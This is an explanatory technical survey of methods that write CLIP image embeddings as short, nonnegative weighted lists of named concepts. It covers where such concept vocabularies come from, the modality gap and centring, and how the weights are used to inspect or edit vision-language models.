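# Decomposing Image Embeddings into Named Concepts to Inspect and Edit Vision-Language Models

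## What it means to write an image embedding as a weighted list of concepts

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images and text together. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns an image into a vector of several hundred numbers, called its embedding, and turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. The two vectors point in similar directions when the phrase fits the image. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes CLIP as arguably the default vision component of multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and generate text.

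The numbers in an image embedding mean nothing to a human reader. One way to put them into words is to approximate the embedding as a sum of the vectors of a few words, each multiplied by a positive weight. This gives a short list, such as "cat 0.05, shower 0.05", which a person can check against the picture. They can also edit the embedding by removing a word from the list and adding up the remaining weighted vectors.

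### How CLIP compares images with words

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each ends in a linear projection into a shared space, and CLIP then scales the resulting vector to length one. CLIP compares two vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which for vectors of length one is their dot product. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. Each training step computes all N × N cosines for a batch of N pairs (32,768 in their case). The loss function raises the cosines of the N true pairs and lowers those of the N² − N false ones, so the task is to match each image to its own text and vice versa.

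This yields a classifier for almost any set of labels without further training, a method called zero-shot classification. To sort photographs into "cat", "dog" and "ship", one puts each label into a template such as "A photo of a cat", encodes the three sentences, and computes the cosine of each with the image's embedding. A softmax turns the cosines into probabilities, and the most probable label is the prediction. Radford and colleagues point out that the text encoder generates the weights of a linear classifier, with one weight vector per class name. They also found that a bare word can be ambiguous, which is a problem for any dictionary of single words. For example, ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has one "crane" class for the machine and another for the bird.

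A decomposition has to divide an image's embedding vector among words. Zero-shot scores don't do this, because the classifier scores each word separately. "Cat", "tabby cat" and "kitten" may all score high for the same photograph, but the scores don't show how much of the vector the three words account for together.

### Why nobody can read the coordinates directly

CLIP's training gives no reason to expect individual coordinates of an embedding to stand for concepts such as fur or water. If every image and text embedding is multiplied by the same rotation matrix R, each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones. Yet (Rx)·(Ry) = x·y for any two vectors, so every cosine, the training loss and every zero-shot prediction stay the same. In *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that if a contrastive loss depends only on such pairwise products,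 any rotation of an optimal solution is also optimal. Their experiments used models trained only on images, but the argument should carry over to CLIP because its final projection is linear and can absorb any rotation.

Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that the images with the highest values on a single coordinate of an ordinary contrastive model included quite different classes, such as planes and dogs. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that individual neurons inside CLIP-like models also respond strongly to unrelated pictures.

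Rotating all the vectors together does not change the angles between them. If an image's vector is close to a weighted sum of word vectors, it stays close to that sum, with the same weights, after the rotation. Word vectors therefore provide a frame of reference that does not depend on the arbitrary choice of axes.

### The formula, and one image

Write z for the image's embedding and C for the dictionary, a matrix whose columns (called atoms) are the embeddings of the words in a chosen vocabulary. The idea is then

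z ≈ Cw, with w ≥ 0 and most entries of w equal to zero.

The vector w holds one weight for each concept. The residual is the part of the embedding that Cw does not reproduce. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) established this approach for CLIP, using a vocabulary of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases. The main CLIP model in the paper's experiments has embeddings of 512 numbers, so C has 512 rows and 15,000 columns.

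Bhalla and colleagues give the example of a photograph with the human caption "A cat is looking at a bathtub in a bathroom with a toilet." In the list they print for it, "cat" and "shower" have the largest weights, at 0.05 each. "Tabby cat", "scratching" and "shampoo" follow at 0.03 each, and "sink" is sixth at 0.02.

The list is recognisably about the picture, but its top six concepts leave out "bathtub" and "toilet" and include "shampoo", which the caption does not mention. Each weight is an amount of that word's vector, not a probability, so the weights need not add up to one. A word can be included because its vector points in a useful direction, even if it doesn't name an object in the picture. In another example, an orange with a sad face and a knife stuck in it, "vitamin c" has the largest weight and "depression" the fourth largest, but "knife" is not among the seven concepts printed.

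### Why the weights must be few and never negative

The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more atoms (15,000) than the space has dimensions (512). If the weights could take any value, Cw = z would in general have infinitely many exact solutions. Nearly all of them would be useless to a reader because they would combine thousands of words with positive and negative weights that largely cancel. The two constraints restrict the weights to solutions a person can use, but these solutions only approximate z.

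Sparsity keeps the list short enough to read. The evidence on how short it should be comes mainly from *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a study of 125 people recruited online. Participants saw images with a set of concepts, marked which concepts were present, and guessed an image classifier's output. They recognised 71.7% of the concepts in the image when they had 8 to judge, 61.0% with 16, and 56.8% with 32, while the median time per image rose from 17 to 46 seconds. When offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% preferred between 8 and 32, and 6% preferred 64. Bhalla and colleagues cite this study for a ceiling of 32 concepts, along with linguistics studies in which people describe a thing with up to 20 properties, and recommend 10 to 30 nonzero weights in practice.

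The 32-concept limit is less firm than it sounds. Recognition was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts, so 32 is not a distinct threshold. Participants also had to judge which concepts were absent, which readers of a SpLiCE list don't have to do. Even a short list doesn't guarantee that people understand the classifier. People given 8-concept explanations guessed its output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who saw only example images.

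The weights must be nonnegative so that each concept listed is something the image contains. A weight of −0.04 on "tiger" would have to mean something like "not tiger", which doesn't identify anything in the image because it describes a teacup as well as a snowfield. Negative weights could represent antonyms, with minus "day" meaning "night", if CLIP placed opposites in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1.

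Subtracting a word's embedding is not equivalent to adding the embedding of its opposite, which would require the two to have a cosine near −1. Bhalla and colleagues took 71 pairs of antonyms from a dataset of objects in different states and found an average cosine of 0.72, so the two words of a pair point in much the same direction. The average fell to 0.14, close to a right angle, after they centred the embeddings by subtracting the average word vector from each. Centring is part of their remedy for the modality gap, the separation between CLIP's image region and its text region. They also put "not" in front of every word in the vocabulary. The word and its negation had an average cosine of 0.87 before centring and 0.61 after it, which suggests that "not" has little effect on the text encoder's output.

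Antonyms have their own directions, so the dictionary should include both words, and an image of a dark street can then be given a positive weight on "night". When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights in an experiment, the reconstruction was slightly closer to the original embedding, but the chosen concepts matched human captions less well.

Requiring nonnegative weights also limits which vectors the sum can reach. The possible sums fill only a cone, the region that the atoms enclose as seen from the origin. Any part of an image's vector outside the cone stays in the residual, however many words the list is allowed. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) uses this "concept cone" to compare many methods that otherwise look unrelated.

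### Where the method comes from

The sparsity and nonnegativity constraints both predate CLIP. Sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied to natural images in 1996, represents a signal with a few atoms from an overcomplete dictionary. *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) defines nonnegative matrix factorisation as approximating a nonnegative matrix by a low-rank product of two nonnegative matrices. Lee and Seung made the method famous in 1999 by applying it to photographs of faces. It recovered recognisable facial parts because components that can only be added cannot cancel each other.

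Hoyer joined the two ideas in 2002 as nonnegative sparse coding, and Murphy and colleagues carried them over to language in 2012 with nonnegative sparse embeddings of words. Derby, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Using sparse semantic embeddings learned from multimodal text and image data*, who trace this history, used an extension of the 2012 method to merge word vectors with image vectors. The 2012 objective is worth writing out, because the later methods differ from it in one respect that matters a great deal. For word vectors x₁, x₂ and so on, it asks for the dictionary D and the codes a₁, a₂ and so on that minimise

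Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − aᵢD‖² + λ Σᵢ ‖aᵢ‖₁, with every aᵢ ≥ 0 and no atom longer than one.

The first term measures the error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the weights, and a larger λ drives more of them to zero. Here the computer chooses the dictionary and the weights together. The atoms it finds have no names, so someone has to look at the words or images that use an atom and guess what it stands for. Rocchi and colleagues also stress that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same data equally well, so a good fit does not show that the atoms are meaningful. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn such a dictionary from a model's activations, have the same problem. Modest changes in their settings can produce very different atoms.

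SpLiCE fixes the dictionary C in advance and solves only for the weights. This makes the problem easier, because with C fixed the same kind of objective is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Each atom is the embedding of a known word, so it already has a name. However, the vocabulary limits what the list can express, and content without a word of its own is represented by neighbouring words or left in the residual. In the closest earlier work, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) also wrote CLIP image embeddings as sparse sums of concept vectors, but they used task-specific vocabularies and allowed negative weights.

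Later papers have taken this work in different directions. *ICED* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps SpLiCE's formula but has a multimodal language model write the vocabulary, and it uses the weights to make CLIP forget a concept. *From Weights to Concepts* applies sparse concept decomposition to the weight matrices inside CLIP's vision encoder, without using any images. *Sparse CLIP* trains a CLIP model to have sparse, readable features from the start.

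### When a short list should exist

Nothing so far guarantees that an image's vector lies near any short sum of word vectors. Bhalla and colleagues set out conditions under which it would. They imagine that a vector ω of concept amounts, none of them negative, generates each image or text together with a vector ε of everything else, such as camera orientation and lighting in a photograph or the choice between synonyms in a sentence. Four conditions then suffice:

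1. Each image or text involves few concepts, so most entries of ω are zero.
2. The embedding depends on ω and not on ε.
3. The embedding is a linear function of ω.
4. The image encoder and the text encoder give the same vector for the same ω.

The proof starts from the fact that any ω is a sum of single concepts, each multiplied by its amount. The second and third conditions imply that the image's embedding is the same sum, with each concept replaced by the vector that the image encoder gives for it alone. The fourth allows that vector to be replaced with the text encoder's, which the proof takes to be the embedding of a single word. The first condition keeps the number of terms small. The embedding is then exactly Cw, where w is the vector of concept amounts.

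Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that the conditions hold exactly, and some plainly fail. The fourth fails unless one corrects for the modality gap. The second is in doubt because CLIP also encodes how a picture was taken, as shown by "macro shot" in one of their concept lists and "blackandwhite bw" in another. One has to either count these as concepts or give up the condition. The third holds at best for the directions of embeddings. It cannot be literally true, because doubling every amount in ω would have to double the embedding, and an embedding's length is always one.

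The argument depends mostly on linearity, which is the condition that was tested. The image test placed one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right, embedded the composite and the two originals, and solved for the two weights that best rebuild the composite's vector from the originals' vectors. For text, the composite was one passage appended to another.

| Data | Weight of first input | Weight of second input | Cosine of rebuilt and actual vector |
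|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR100 (small photographs) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| MIT States (objects in various states) | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| COCO captions (text) | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

We would expect weights near one half if the composite's vector were the average of its parts. But a cosine of 0.76, an angle of roughly 40 degrees, means that the two originals account for about 58% of the squared length of the composite's vector. That cosine is still well above chance. If the average cosine between embeddings of the same kind is around 0.3, as Bhalla and colleagues report, an unrelated third image would score only about 0.37 on this test. So CLIP is fairly additive, with a large remainder, at least for pictures that sit side by side without touching.

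They call the setting a toy one, and it leaves out relations, which ought to be the hardest thing for a sum of words to capture. "A dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog" involve the same three concepts, and a weighted list cannot record who chases whom. How much information the list loses depends on how far CLIP encodes such relations to begin with. Bhalla and colleagues cite work which found that vision-language models behave much like bags of words. If so, the list may lose little that the embedding had.

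### Three different things called editing

Writers on the subject use "editing" for three operations that differ in what they change and how long the change lasts.

The lightest edit changes the representation of a single image. One computes w, sets the weight on "glasses" to zero, and multiplies the edited w by C to get a new vector for that photograph. This does not change CLIP itself, so the embeddings of other photographs of people in glasses will still include the concept unless they are edited too.

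A second operation changes a classifier that takes the concept weights as input. Such a classifier is close to a concept bottleneck model, which first scores concepts and then predicts a label from the scores. If the classifier is linear, with a matrix V that turns w into class scores, one can set the column of V for "glasses" to zero. This affects the classifier in the same way as zeroing the "glasses" weight in every image, so Bhalla and colleagues treat the two edits as equivalent. The edit applies to every future image but only within that classifier, so any other program that reads CLIP's embeddings still receives the information about glasses.

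The third changes CLIP's parameters. Lin and colleagues retrain the image encoder, with the text encoder frozen, so that the image embeddings can no longer be used to recognise the target concept. They use the concept weights only during retraining, to separate the part of each embedding that should go from the part that should stay. The retrained encoder then produces the altered embeddings for everyone who runs it, without a list or dictionary. A request to delete data from a model requires this kind of edit, because the first two leave the original encoder intact for anyone who has a copy.

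## Choosing where the concepts come from

Each of these edits starts from a dictionary of concepts, and an edit can set the "glasses" weight to zero only if "glasses" is in the dictionary. Researchers have taken their concepts from image captions, from a list that a language model writes for the task, or from the embeddings themselves. In the last case, an algorithm finds the directions and somebody names them afterwards.

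### Words mined from captions

Bhalla and colleagues wanted SpLiCE's vocabulary to cover anything CLIP might have learnt, whatever the task. They took it from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs on which many versions of CLIP trained. The recipe is short:

1. Discard samples that are not safe for work, such as pornography.
2. Count the single words and two-word phrases in the remaining captions.
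3. Embed them with CLIP's text encoder and prune the list until no two have a cosine above 0.9.
4. Drop any two-word phrase whose vector has a cosine above 0.9 with the average of its two words' vectors, since it adds almost nothing to them.
5. Keep the 10,000 commonest single words and the 5,000 commonest phrases.

Building the dictionary from a vocabulary takes little compute, because the text encoder processes the vocabulary only once and the same dictionary works for every image. Bhalla and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single A100 graphics card and needed it only to run CLIP.

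A threshold of 0.9 removes little besides near-duplicates. It keeps most antonyms, which a method without negative weights needs, but it also keeps many related words. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) grouped the LAION vocabulary by text-embedding similarity into 120 clusters of synonyms and related words, with a median of about 110 words each. The 25 strongest concepts for an image class came from a median of 16 clusters, or only 9 without a module that calibrates each concept's contribution. Removing "dog" from an embedding may therefore require finding several other words that carry part of its weight.

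Bhalla and colleagues compared lists of 5,000 and 10,000 single words on CIFAR100, taking each size once from LAION captions and once from the captions of COCO, a research collection of everyday photographs. The two lists of 10,000 performed almost identically. The lists of 5,000 rebuilt the embeddings just as closely but gave lower zero-shot accuracy. So the size of the list mattered more than which captions it came from, at least for the common objects in CIFAR100. Specialised subjects are harder because one or two common words can't describe them well. Many ImageNet classes are animals with names like "red-breasted merganser", and accuracy on ImageNet rose significantly when the class names were added to the dictionary.

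*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) proposes a more direct test of whether a concept list is large enough. It starts from about 13,000 words that are frequent in COCO captions and prunes them by CLIP similarity to an intermediate list of 1,500. The test erases every listed concept from an image's embedding and checks whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, the list probably lacks whatever the prediction depends on. When the erasure uses SpLiCE, the test must exclude images whose prediction changes when SpLiCE rebuilds the embedding, before any concept is erased.

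The safety filter in SpLiCE's recipe can defeat the purpose of an audit. *From Weights to Concepts* found that some directions inside CLIP's vision encoder encode nudity and violence, and auditors can't identify or suppress those directions with a vocabulary that lacks the words for them. The paper compares four pools of concepts: SpLiCE's list, the lexical database WordNet, 3,498 image descriptions from ChatGPT, and ConceptNet, a public network of general knowledge with over 1.3 million entries. It chooses ConceptNet, partly because ConceptNet includes the unsafe words. But 1.3 million atoms take up about 4 gigabytes at 768 numbers per vector, compared with roughly 30 megabytes for SpLiCE's 15,000 atoms of 512 numbers.

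The best argument for mined words is that nobody has to guess what the images contain. When Bhalla and colleagues combined the concept lists of ImageNet's monarch butterfly pictures, "lilac flowers" was a prominent concept. They then checked the validation images and found purple flowers in nearly half. Someone listing butterfly attributes could easily have left flowers out.

### Words that a language model writes for the task

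Lin and colleagues, by contrast, know which concept they want to remove. For ICED, they give ChatGPT every image in the forget set (the images showing the concept CLIP should forget) and prompt it for phrases that describe what is visible. They pool the phrases, delete duplicates and discard the infrequent ones. They then add a small set of common background concepts with their synonyms, so that the list also covers the surroundings that the edit should preserve. The paper gives neither the prompt nor the frequency cut-off, so other researchers can't reproduce the list exactly.

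Each image in the forget set requires its own call to the language model. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so forgetting "airplane" could take 5,000 calls.

Lin and colleagues give two reasons for preferring a small list. The first is storage, which matters little at SpLiCE's scale because 30 megabytes is small next to CLIP itself. The second, more serious reason is that irrelevant or redundant atoms interfere with the decomposition. If thousands of unrelated words are available, some will have vectors that happen to point towards whatever the relevant words left unexplained, and the decomposition will give them weight. But a short list can still be redundant, since fifty phrases about aircraft may overlap more than fifty words picked at random from LAION.

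In Lin and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, 500 concepts were enough for CLIP to lose most of its ability to recognise the target class, while accuracy on the other classes stayed stable. CIFAR-10 is an easy case, with ten broad classes and tiny images. The experiment also tested forgetting, which might not require a complete description of an image. A dictionary of 500 concepts is not even overcomplete, because the paper's two CLIP models have embeddings with 1,024 and 512 dimensions. Lin and colleagues varied the number of concepts but not their source, so the experiment doesn't show that a mined list would have done worse. Bhalla and colleagues had reported lower zero-shot accuracy with an earlier vocabulary from a language model.

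A procedure from July 2026 constrains the language model much more tightly. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) explains the internal activations of ordinary image classifiers rather than CLIP embeddings, but it also needs a vocabulary. The procedure gives gpt-4o-mini only a class name and requests exactly 25 visual concepts of two or three lowercase words, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. A strict output format rejects anything in a different form. The prompt bans the class name, its synonyms and filler such as "object", and lists the phrases already accepted to encourage new ones in later rounds.

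The first filter uses word rules to remove duplicates, filler and phrases that repeat the class name. The second uses CLIP to rank the remaining phrases by their cosine similarity with the average embedding of up to 100 images of the class. The program goes down this ranking and accepts a phrase only if its cosine similarity with every phrase already accepted is below 0.80. If ten rounds don't produce 25 concepts, the program runs up to five more without the CLIP filter, so a difficult class can end up with phrases that were never checked against an image. Generating the list takes about 15 seconds per class.

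Akash and colleagues ban the class name because an explanation like "the model saw a cat because of the cat" is useless. ICED needs the name because it can only suppress a target that has an atom. The stricter similarity limit of 0.80 would probably remove one word from a fair number of Bhalla and colleagues' antonym pairs, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.11. Losing those words does little harm when describing the parts of a cat, but a general vocabulary needs them.

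Akash and colleagues also varied the number of concepts per class. They removed the most important concepts and scored how much the prediction worsened, so a higher score means the concepts mattered more to the classifier. The score was 0.860 with 10 concepts, 0.902 with 25, 0.953 with 50 and 0.956 with 100, so most of the gain came by 50. But these counts are per class, so a task-specific list is short mainly because the task covers few classes. The paper's main experiment covers 500 ImageNet classes, which at 25 phrases each makes 12,500 phrases, close to the size of SpLiCE's vocabulary.

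### Directions learned from the embeddings

Some of what CLIP encodes may have no short name. To look for it, one can learn the dictionary from a large collection of embeddings, usually with a sparse autoencoder. *TEVI* (2026), which uses one to edit CLIP's image embeddings, describes the standard form. An embedding x of d numbers goes through these steps:

1. The network subtracts a learnt offset b_pre from x.
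2. It multiplies the result by an encoder matrix W_E and adds a second offset b_E. This gives one score for each of d₁ features, where d₁ is usually much larger than d.
3. A function called ReLU replaces every negative score with zero. The result is z = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(x − b_pre) + b_E), which plays the same role as the concept weights w.
4. A decoder matrix W_D holds one vector per feature. The network multiplies each vector by its feature's score and adds them up to get x̃, an approximation of x.

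As in the 2012 method for word vectors, training balances the error, here ‖x − x̃‖₂, against a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses a common variant that keeps only the k largest scores. The user can then set the number of active features directly instead of adjusting λ to get the desired number.

The vectors in the decoder are the atoms of the dictionary. SpLiCE solves an optimisation problem for each image, whereas a trained autoencoder computes the weights in one pass. But the autoencoder requires collecting embeddings and training the network beforehand.

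Naming the features remains a separate step, as *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) points out. One can guess a name from the images that activate a feature or choose the word whose text embedding is nearest to it, but the nearest word is sometimes a poor label. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) learns a small cone of directions for each concept and describes the cone with the five closest of 10,000 LAION words. For one version of the method, the words for "electronic" included "clock" and "train".

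The modality gap may be part of the problem. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) assumes that a concept can have different directions in CLIP's image and text embeddings. If so, the text embedding nearest to an image direction may belong to a different concept. Work by Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), cited in *Sparse CLIP*, provides evidence of such a split. They trained autoencoders on images and text together and found that most features responded to only one of the two.

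### Training CLIP to be sparse from the start

*Sparse CLIP* avoids the split by changing how CLIP itself is trained. It adds a ReLU after the final projection to prevent negative coordinates, and it makes the projection 72 times wider, which takes the embedding from 768 numbers to 55,296. It keeps CLIP's contrastive loss and uses no decoder. The ReLU prevents the model from rotating its embeddings freely, because a rotation would generally make some coordinates negative. Individual coordinates can therefore acquire a stable meaning.

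Both changes are necessary. In trials with 15 million image-text pairs, adding the ReLU alone lowered accuracy, and widening the projection helped only when the ReLU was also used. Using a penalty or a top-k rule to force most features to zero from the start of training worked less well than the ReLU, which let sparsity develop gradually.

The full-size sparse model, trained on 2.2 billion pairs, had an average zero-shot accuracy of 75.6% on six standard benchmarks, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP model trained in the same way. Adding an autoencoder to a finished, smaller CLIP model lowered that model's average from 57.5% to 56.6%. However, the sparse model was worse at matching images with captions. It ranked the right image first for 43.7% of COCO captions, compared with 45.5% for the ordinary model. According to the paper, this may be because the sparse model concentrates on the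 main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several subjects.

Naming is still the last step, but it is easier because most features respond to both images and text. The procedure runs 98,619 English words through the text encoder and labels each feature with the words that activate it most. For most features, the top words match the top images, but some labels need interpretation. For example, one feature responds to images of British currency, buildings and food, but its top words are mostly city names.

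These embeddings are sparse for vectors of 55,296 numbers, but they still have many active features for a person to read. An average ImageNet picture activates 344 features in the sparser of the two full-size models and 469 in the other, well above the 10 to 30 concepts that Bhalla and colleagues recommend. Training from scratch is also expensive, and the wider projection adds 14% to the vision encoder's parameters. The paper does not establish whether the gain in accuracy comes from these extra parameters rather than the sparsity. The approach is of little help in explaining or editing a CLIP model already in use, because findings about the new model's features do not carry over directly to the old one.

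### Rotating the axes without adding any

CEDAR, the method in *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026), works on an already trained model and keeps the embedding at its original size. CLIP's training fixes the angles between embeddings but not the axes, so CEDAR looks for axes on which each image needs only a few large coordinates. It subtracts the average embedding b, multiplies by an orthogonal matrix U, keeps the k coordinates with the largest absolute values, sets the rest to zero and rotates back. CEDAR learns the U that makes the rebuilt embeddings closest to the originals.

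Because U only rotates the embeddings, it can't reduce the error by shrinking or stretching them, only by concentrating each one's content in fewer coordinates. Training starts by keeping all coordinates and gradually lowers the number kept, k, to 10. After that, k varies at random between 1 and 19 so that the axes don't depend on one setting. Each axis then gets the name of the word whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with it. If no coordinates are dropped, reversing the rotation recovers the original embedding exactly.

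Kubaty and colleagues compared CEDAR with four kinds of sparse autoencoder on ImageNet. They adjusted the methods to leave the same share of the embeddings' variance unexplained, then measured the average number of features each used per image.

| Method | Available features | Used at 25% unexplained | Used at 35% unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | 768 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 6,144 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
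| TopK autoencoder | 6,144 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 6,144 | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| ReLU autoencoder | 6,144 | 27.3 | 6.8 |

CEDAR does well for a dictionary one eighth the size, but the best autoencoder needs fewer than half as many features at the lower error. In two small studies, though, with 23 and 22 participants and eight images each, people preferred CEDAR's concept lists to the Matryoshka autoencoder's and more often picked CEDAR's concepts as relevant.

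The design has two drawbacks for a reader of the list. First, CEDAR selects coordinates by absolute value, so a weight can be negative, which brings back the problem of what "minus tiger" would mean. Second, its axes are all at right angles, while related concepts such as "dog" and "wolf" usually have similar vectors. The 768 axes allow at most 768 named features, so many concepts will have to share an axis or spread over several. Kubaty and colleagues acknowledge that orthogonality limits what the method can express, and suggest using text in training to improve the names.

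### What late naming gains and loses

A learned dictionary should reconstruct embeddings better than a list of words, because its atoms are optimized for reconstruction. Bhalla and colleagues compared three dictionaries of 15,000 atoms: words, random vectors, and vectors learned from COCO. The words often reconstructed image embeddings no better than the random vectors did, as measured by cosine similarity, yet they gave considerably better zero-shot accuracy than either alternative. The test may favour the words somewhat, since zero-shot classification compares an image with text embeddings and the word dictionary consists of text embeddings. Even so, the comparison shows that better reconstruction does not guarantee better predictions.

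The learned dictionaries did slightly better on one task, finding the image that matches a text, once the lists had more than 30 concepts. A list that long is near the limit of what people can comfortably read.

Akash and colleagues tested the effect of naming the concepts first. Their method uses CLIP to fix how strongly each named concept applies to each region of an image, and learns only the matching directions inside the classifier. When they let the algorithm learn both the strengths and the directions, which leaves the concepts unnamed, the classifier's accuracy on the rebuilt activations stayed the same, but the score for removing important concepts dropped from 0.902 to 0.507. Naming the concepts first can evidently help the algorithm find directions that the classifier uses. It isn't the only way, since a competing method without names, which also fits the classifier's outputs,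 scored 0.939.

A good fit can prove little, because a wide enough cone can contain nearly any direction by accident. Rocchi and colleagues compared a trained autoencoder with an untrained, randomly weighted one, using ImageNet features from a standard vision network. They took the concept directions of a concept bottleneck model as a reference and measured how much of them each autoencoder's cone could reproduce. The random autoencoder reproduced 87% and the trained one only 17%. However, the trained autoencoder's features were much better at predicting when the reference concepts were active, explaining 71% of the variance compared with 32% for the random one.

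A larger learned dictionary doesn't always bring its features closer to human concepts either. In the same study, the best balance was at about two atoms per dimension. Larger dictionaries covered slightly more of the reference concepts, but their individual features matched those concepts less well. SpLiCE's vocabulary has about 29 atoms per dimension, but its size is less of a problem because each atom already has a name.

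The choice therefore depends on what the user knows at the start.

| Purpose | Suitable source | Reason | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing an unknown dataset | Words mined from captions | Nobody has to predict what the images contain, and one list works for every dataset | Add specialist names, and restore unsafe words if the audit is looking for unsafe content |
| Removing one known concept | Words that a language model writes from the forget set | The target and its usual surroundings each get their own atoms | Check by hand that the target and its synonyms are on the list |
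| Finding unnamed features | Directions learned from the embeddings | The dictionary can represent content that has no short name | Compare several training runs, and check each name against images |

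## Aligning text with images and solving for the concept weights

Once the vocabulary is chosen, computing an image's concept weights takes two stages. CLIP's image and word vectors lie in different parts of the embedding space, so the first stage aligns them. The second stage solves an optimisation problem to find a small set of nonnegative weights.

### Why word vectors cannot simply add up to an image

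Bhalla and colleagues compared the embeddings of random pairs of COCO images and captions. The average cosine similarity was about 0.3 between two images and between two captions, but close to zero between an image and a caption. The embeddings of each modality therefore form a cone around their own average direction, and the two average directions are roughly perpendicular.

These figures also give an estimate of the modality gap. For many unit vectors, the average pairwise cosine is about the squared length of their mean. The image and text means are therefore each about √0.3 ≈ 0.55 long, and two perpendicular means of that length are about 0.77 apart. *Cross the Gap* (2025) measured a gap of 0.82 on COCO for two CLIP models of the size that Bhalla and colleagues used.

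The gap between text and image embeddings blocks a nonnegative fit because nearly every word vector contains some of the text cone's average direction. Positive weights add these components together, and only negative weights could cancel them. The image vector also contains the average direction of the image embeddings, which the dictionary can't match. In the extreme case, where every word vector is at right angles to the image vector, any positive weight makes the fit worse, so the best fit uses no words.

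Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues, who described it in 2022, traced it to initialisation, when encoders with random weights already place images and text in narrow, separate cones. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews later experiments that ruled out this explanation. In *The Geometry of Compromise*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap to the loss function, which pulls each image towards one caption and pushes it away from all the others in the batch. The gap also depends on the training temperature, the number that divides the cosines before the softmax. *Cross the Gap* reports that fine-tuning CLIP produced a gap of 0.88 at a temperature of 0.01 and 0.007 at a temperature of 1.

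### Centring, step by step

Bhalla and colleagues repair the mismatch by subtracting each modality's mean, and Lin and colleagues use the same procedure in ICED:

1. Average the embeddings of a large set of images to get μ_img. SpLiCE uses the COCO training images. Average the embeddings of the vocabulary to get μ_con.
2. Subtract μ_con from each word's embedding and divide the result by its length. These vectors are the columns of C.
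3. Subtract μ_img from the embedding of the image to be explained and divide by the length. This gives z.
4. Solve for the weights w.
5. Divide Cw by its length, add μ_img, and divide by the length once more. The result lies in the image cone again, so one can compare it with class names in the usual way.

After centring, the average cosine similarity is about zero within each modality and between them. Subtracting the means nearly guarantees this, so it is weak evidence that the alignment works. Stronger evidence comes from an ablation by Bhalla and colleagues, in which leaving out the alignment worsened zero-shot accuracy and reconstruction on CIFAR100 and made the concepts match human captions less well on COCO.

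Centring also helps for a geometric reason. Before it, the word vectors all lie to one side of the origin. Afterwards they surround it, because differences from a mean add up to zero. If the words also span the space, as 15,000 words in 512 dimensions almost certainly do, then nonnegative sums of enough words can reach every vector exactly, and a short list leaves something out only because it is short. Lin and colleagues' 500 concepts are too few to span the space of either of their CLIP models, so part of an image may be impossible to represent however many of the concepts are used.

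### What the mean contains

Bhalla and colleagues decomposed μ_img to check whether centring removes content. Uncentred word vectors gave the concepts "closeup", "flickr" and "posed", while centred ones gave "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". These words relate to photographs in general, so Bhalla and colleagues conclude that centring removes information about the modality but not about what distinguishes one image from another.

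Subtracting the same vector from every image loses no information, because it can be added back. Dividing each centred vector by its length loses one number per image, the length itself. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, which applies SpLiCE to text prompts, notes that exact inversion needs this length. If the mean is 0.55 long, a centred image vector has a typical length of √0.7 ≈ 0.84, and step 5 replaces it with 1. Storing the original length and multiplying by it before adding the mean gives a closer reconstruction.

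The list, however, now describes how an image differs from the average. "Posed" should get a weight only if the picture looks more posed than a typical COCO photograph. The choice of reference images therefore matters. A mean over chest X-rays would remove most of "x-ray" from every list, and one over aeroplane photographs would remove much of the concept that ICED is supposed to find. Similarly, if most of the phrases in a vocabulary are about aircraft, their mean, μ_con, points towards aircraft, and subtracting it weakens what the phrases have in common.

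### Whether centring is enough

Centring would completely remove the gap between images and text if the same vector separated every image from its caption. Some recent results support this assumption. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) found that the distance between an image and its caption hardly varies from pair to pair. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) proved that under certain conditions contrastive training leaves a single gap vector, at right angles to the embeddings. *TextME* (2026) relies on the assumption in practice by training networks on centred text embeddings alone and then applying them to centred embeddings of other kinds of data.

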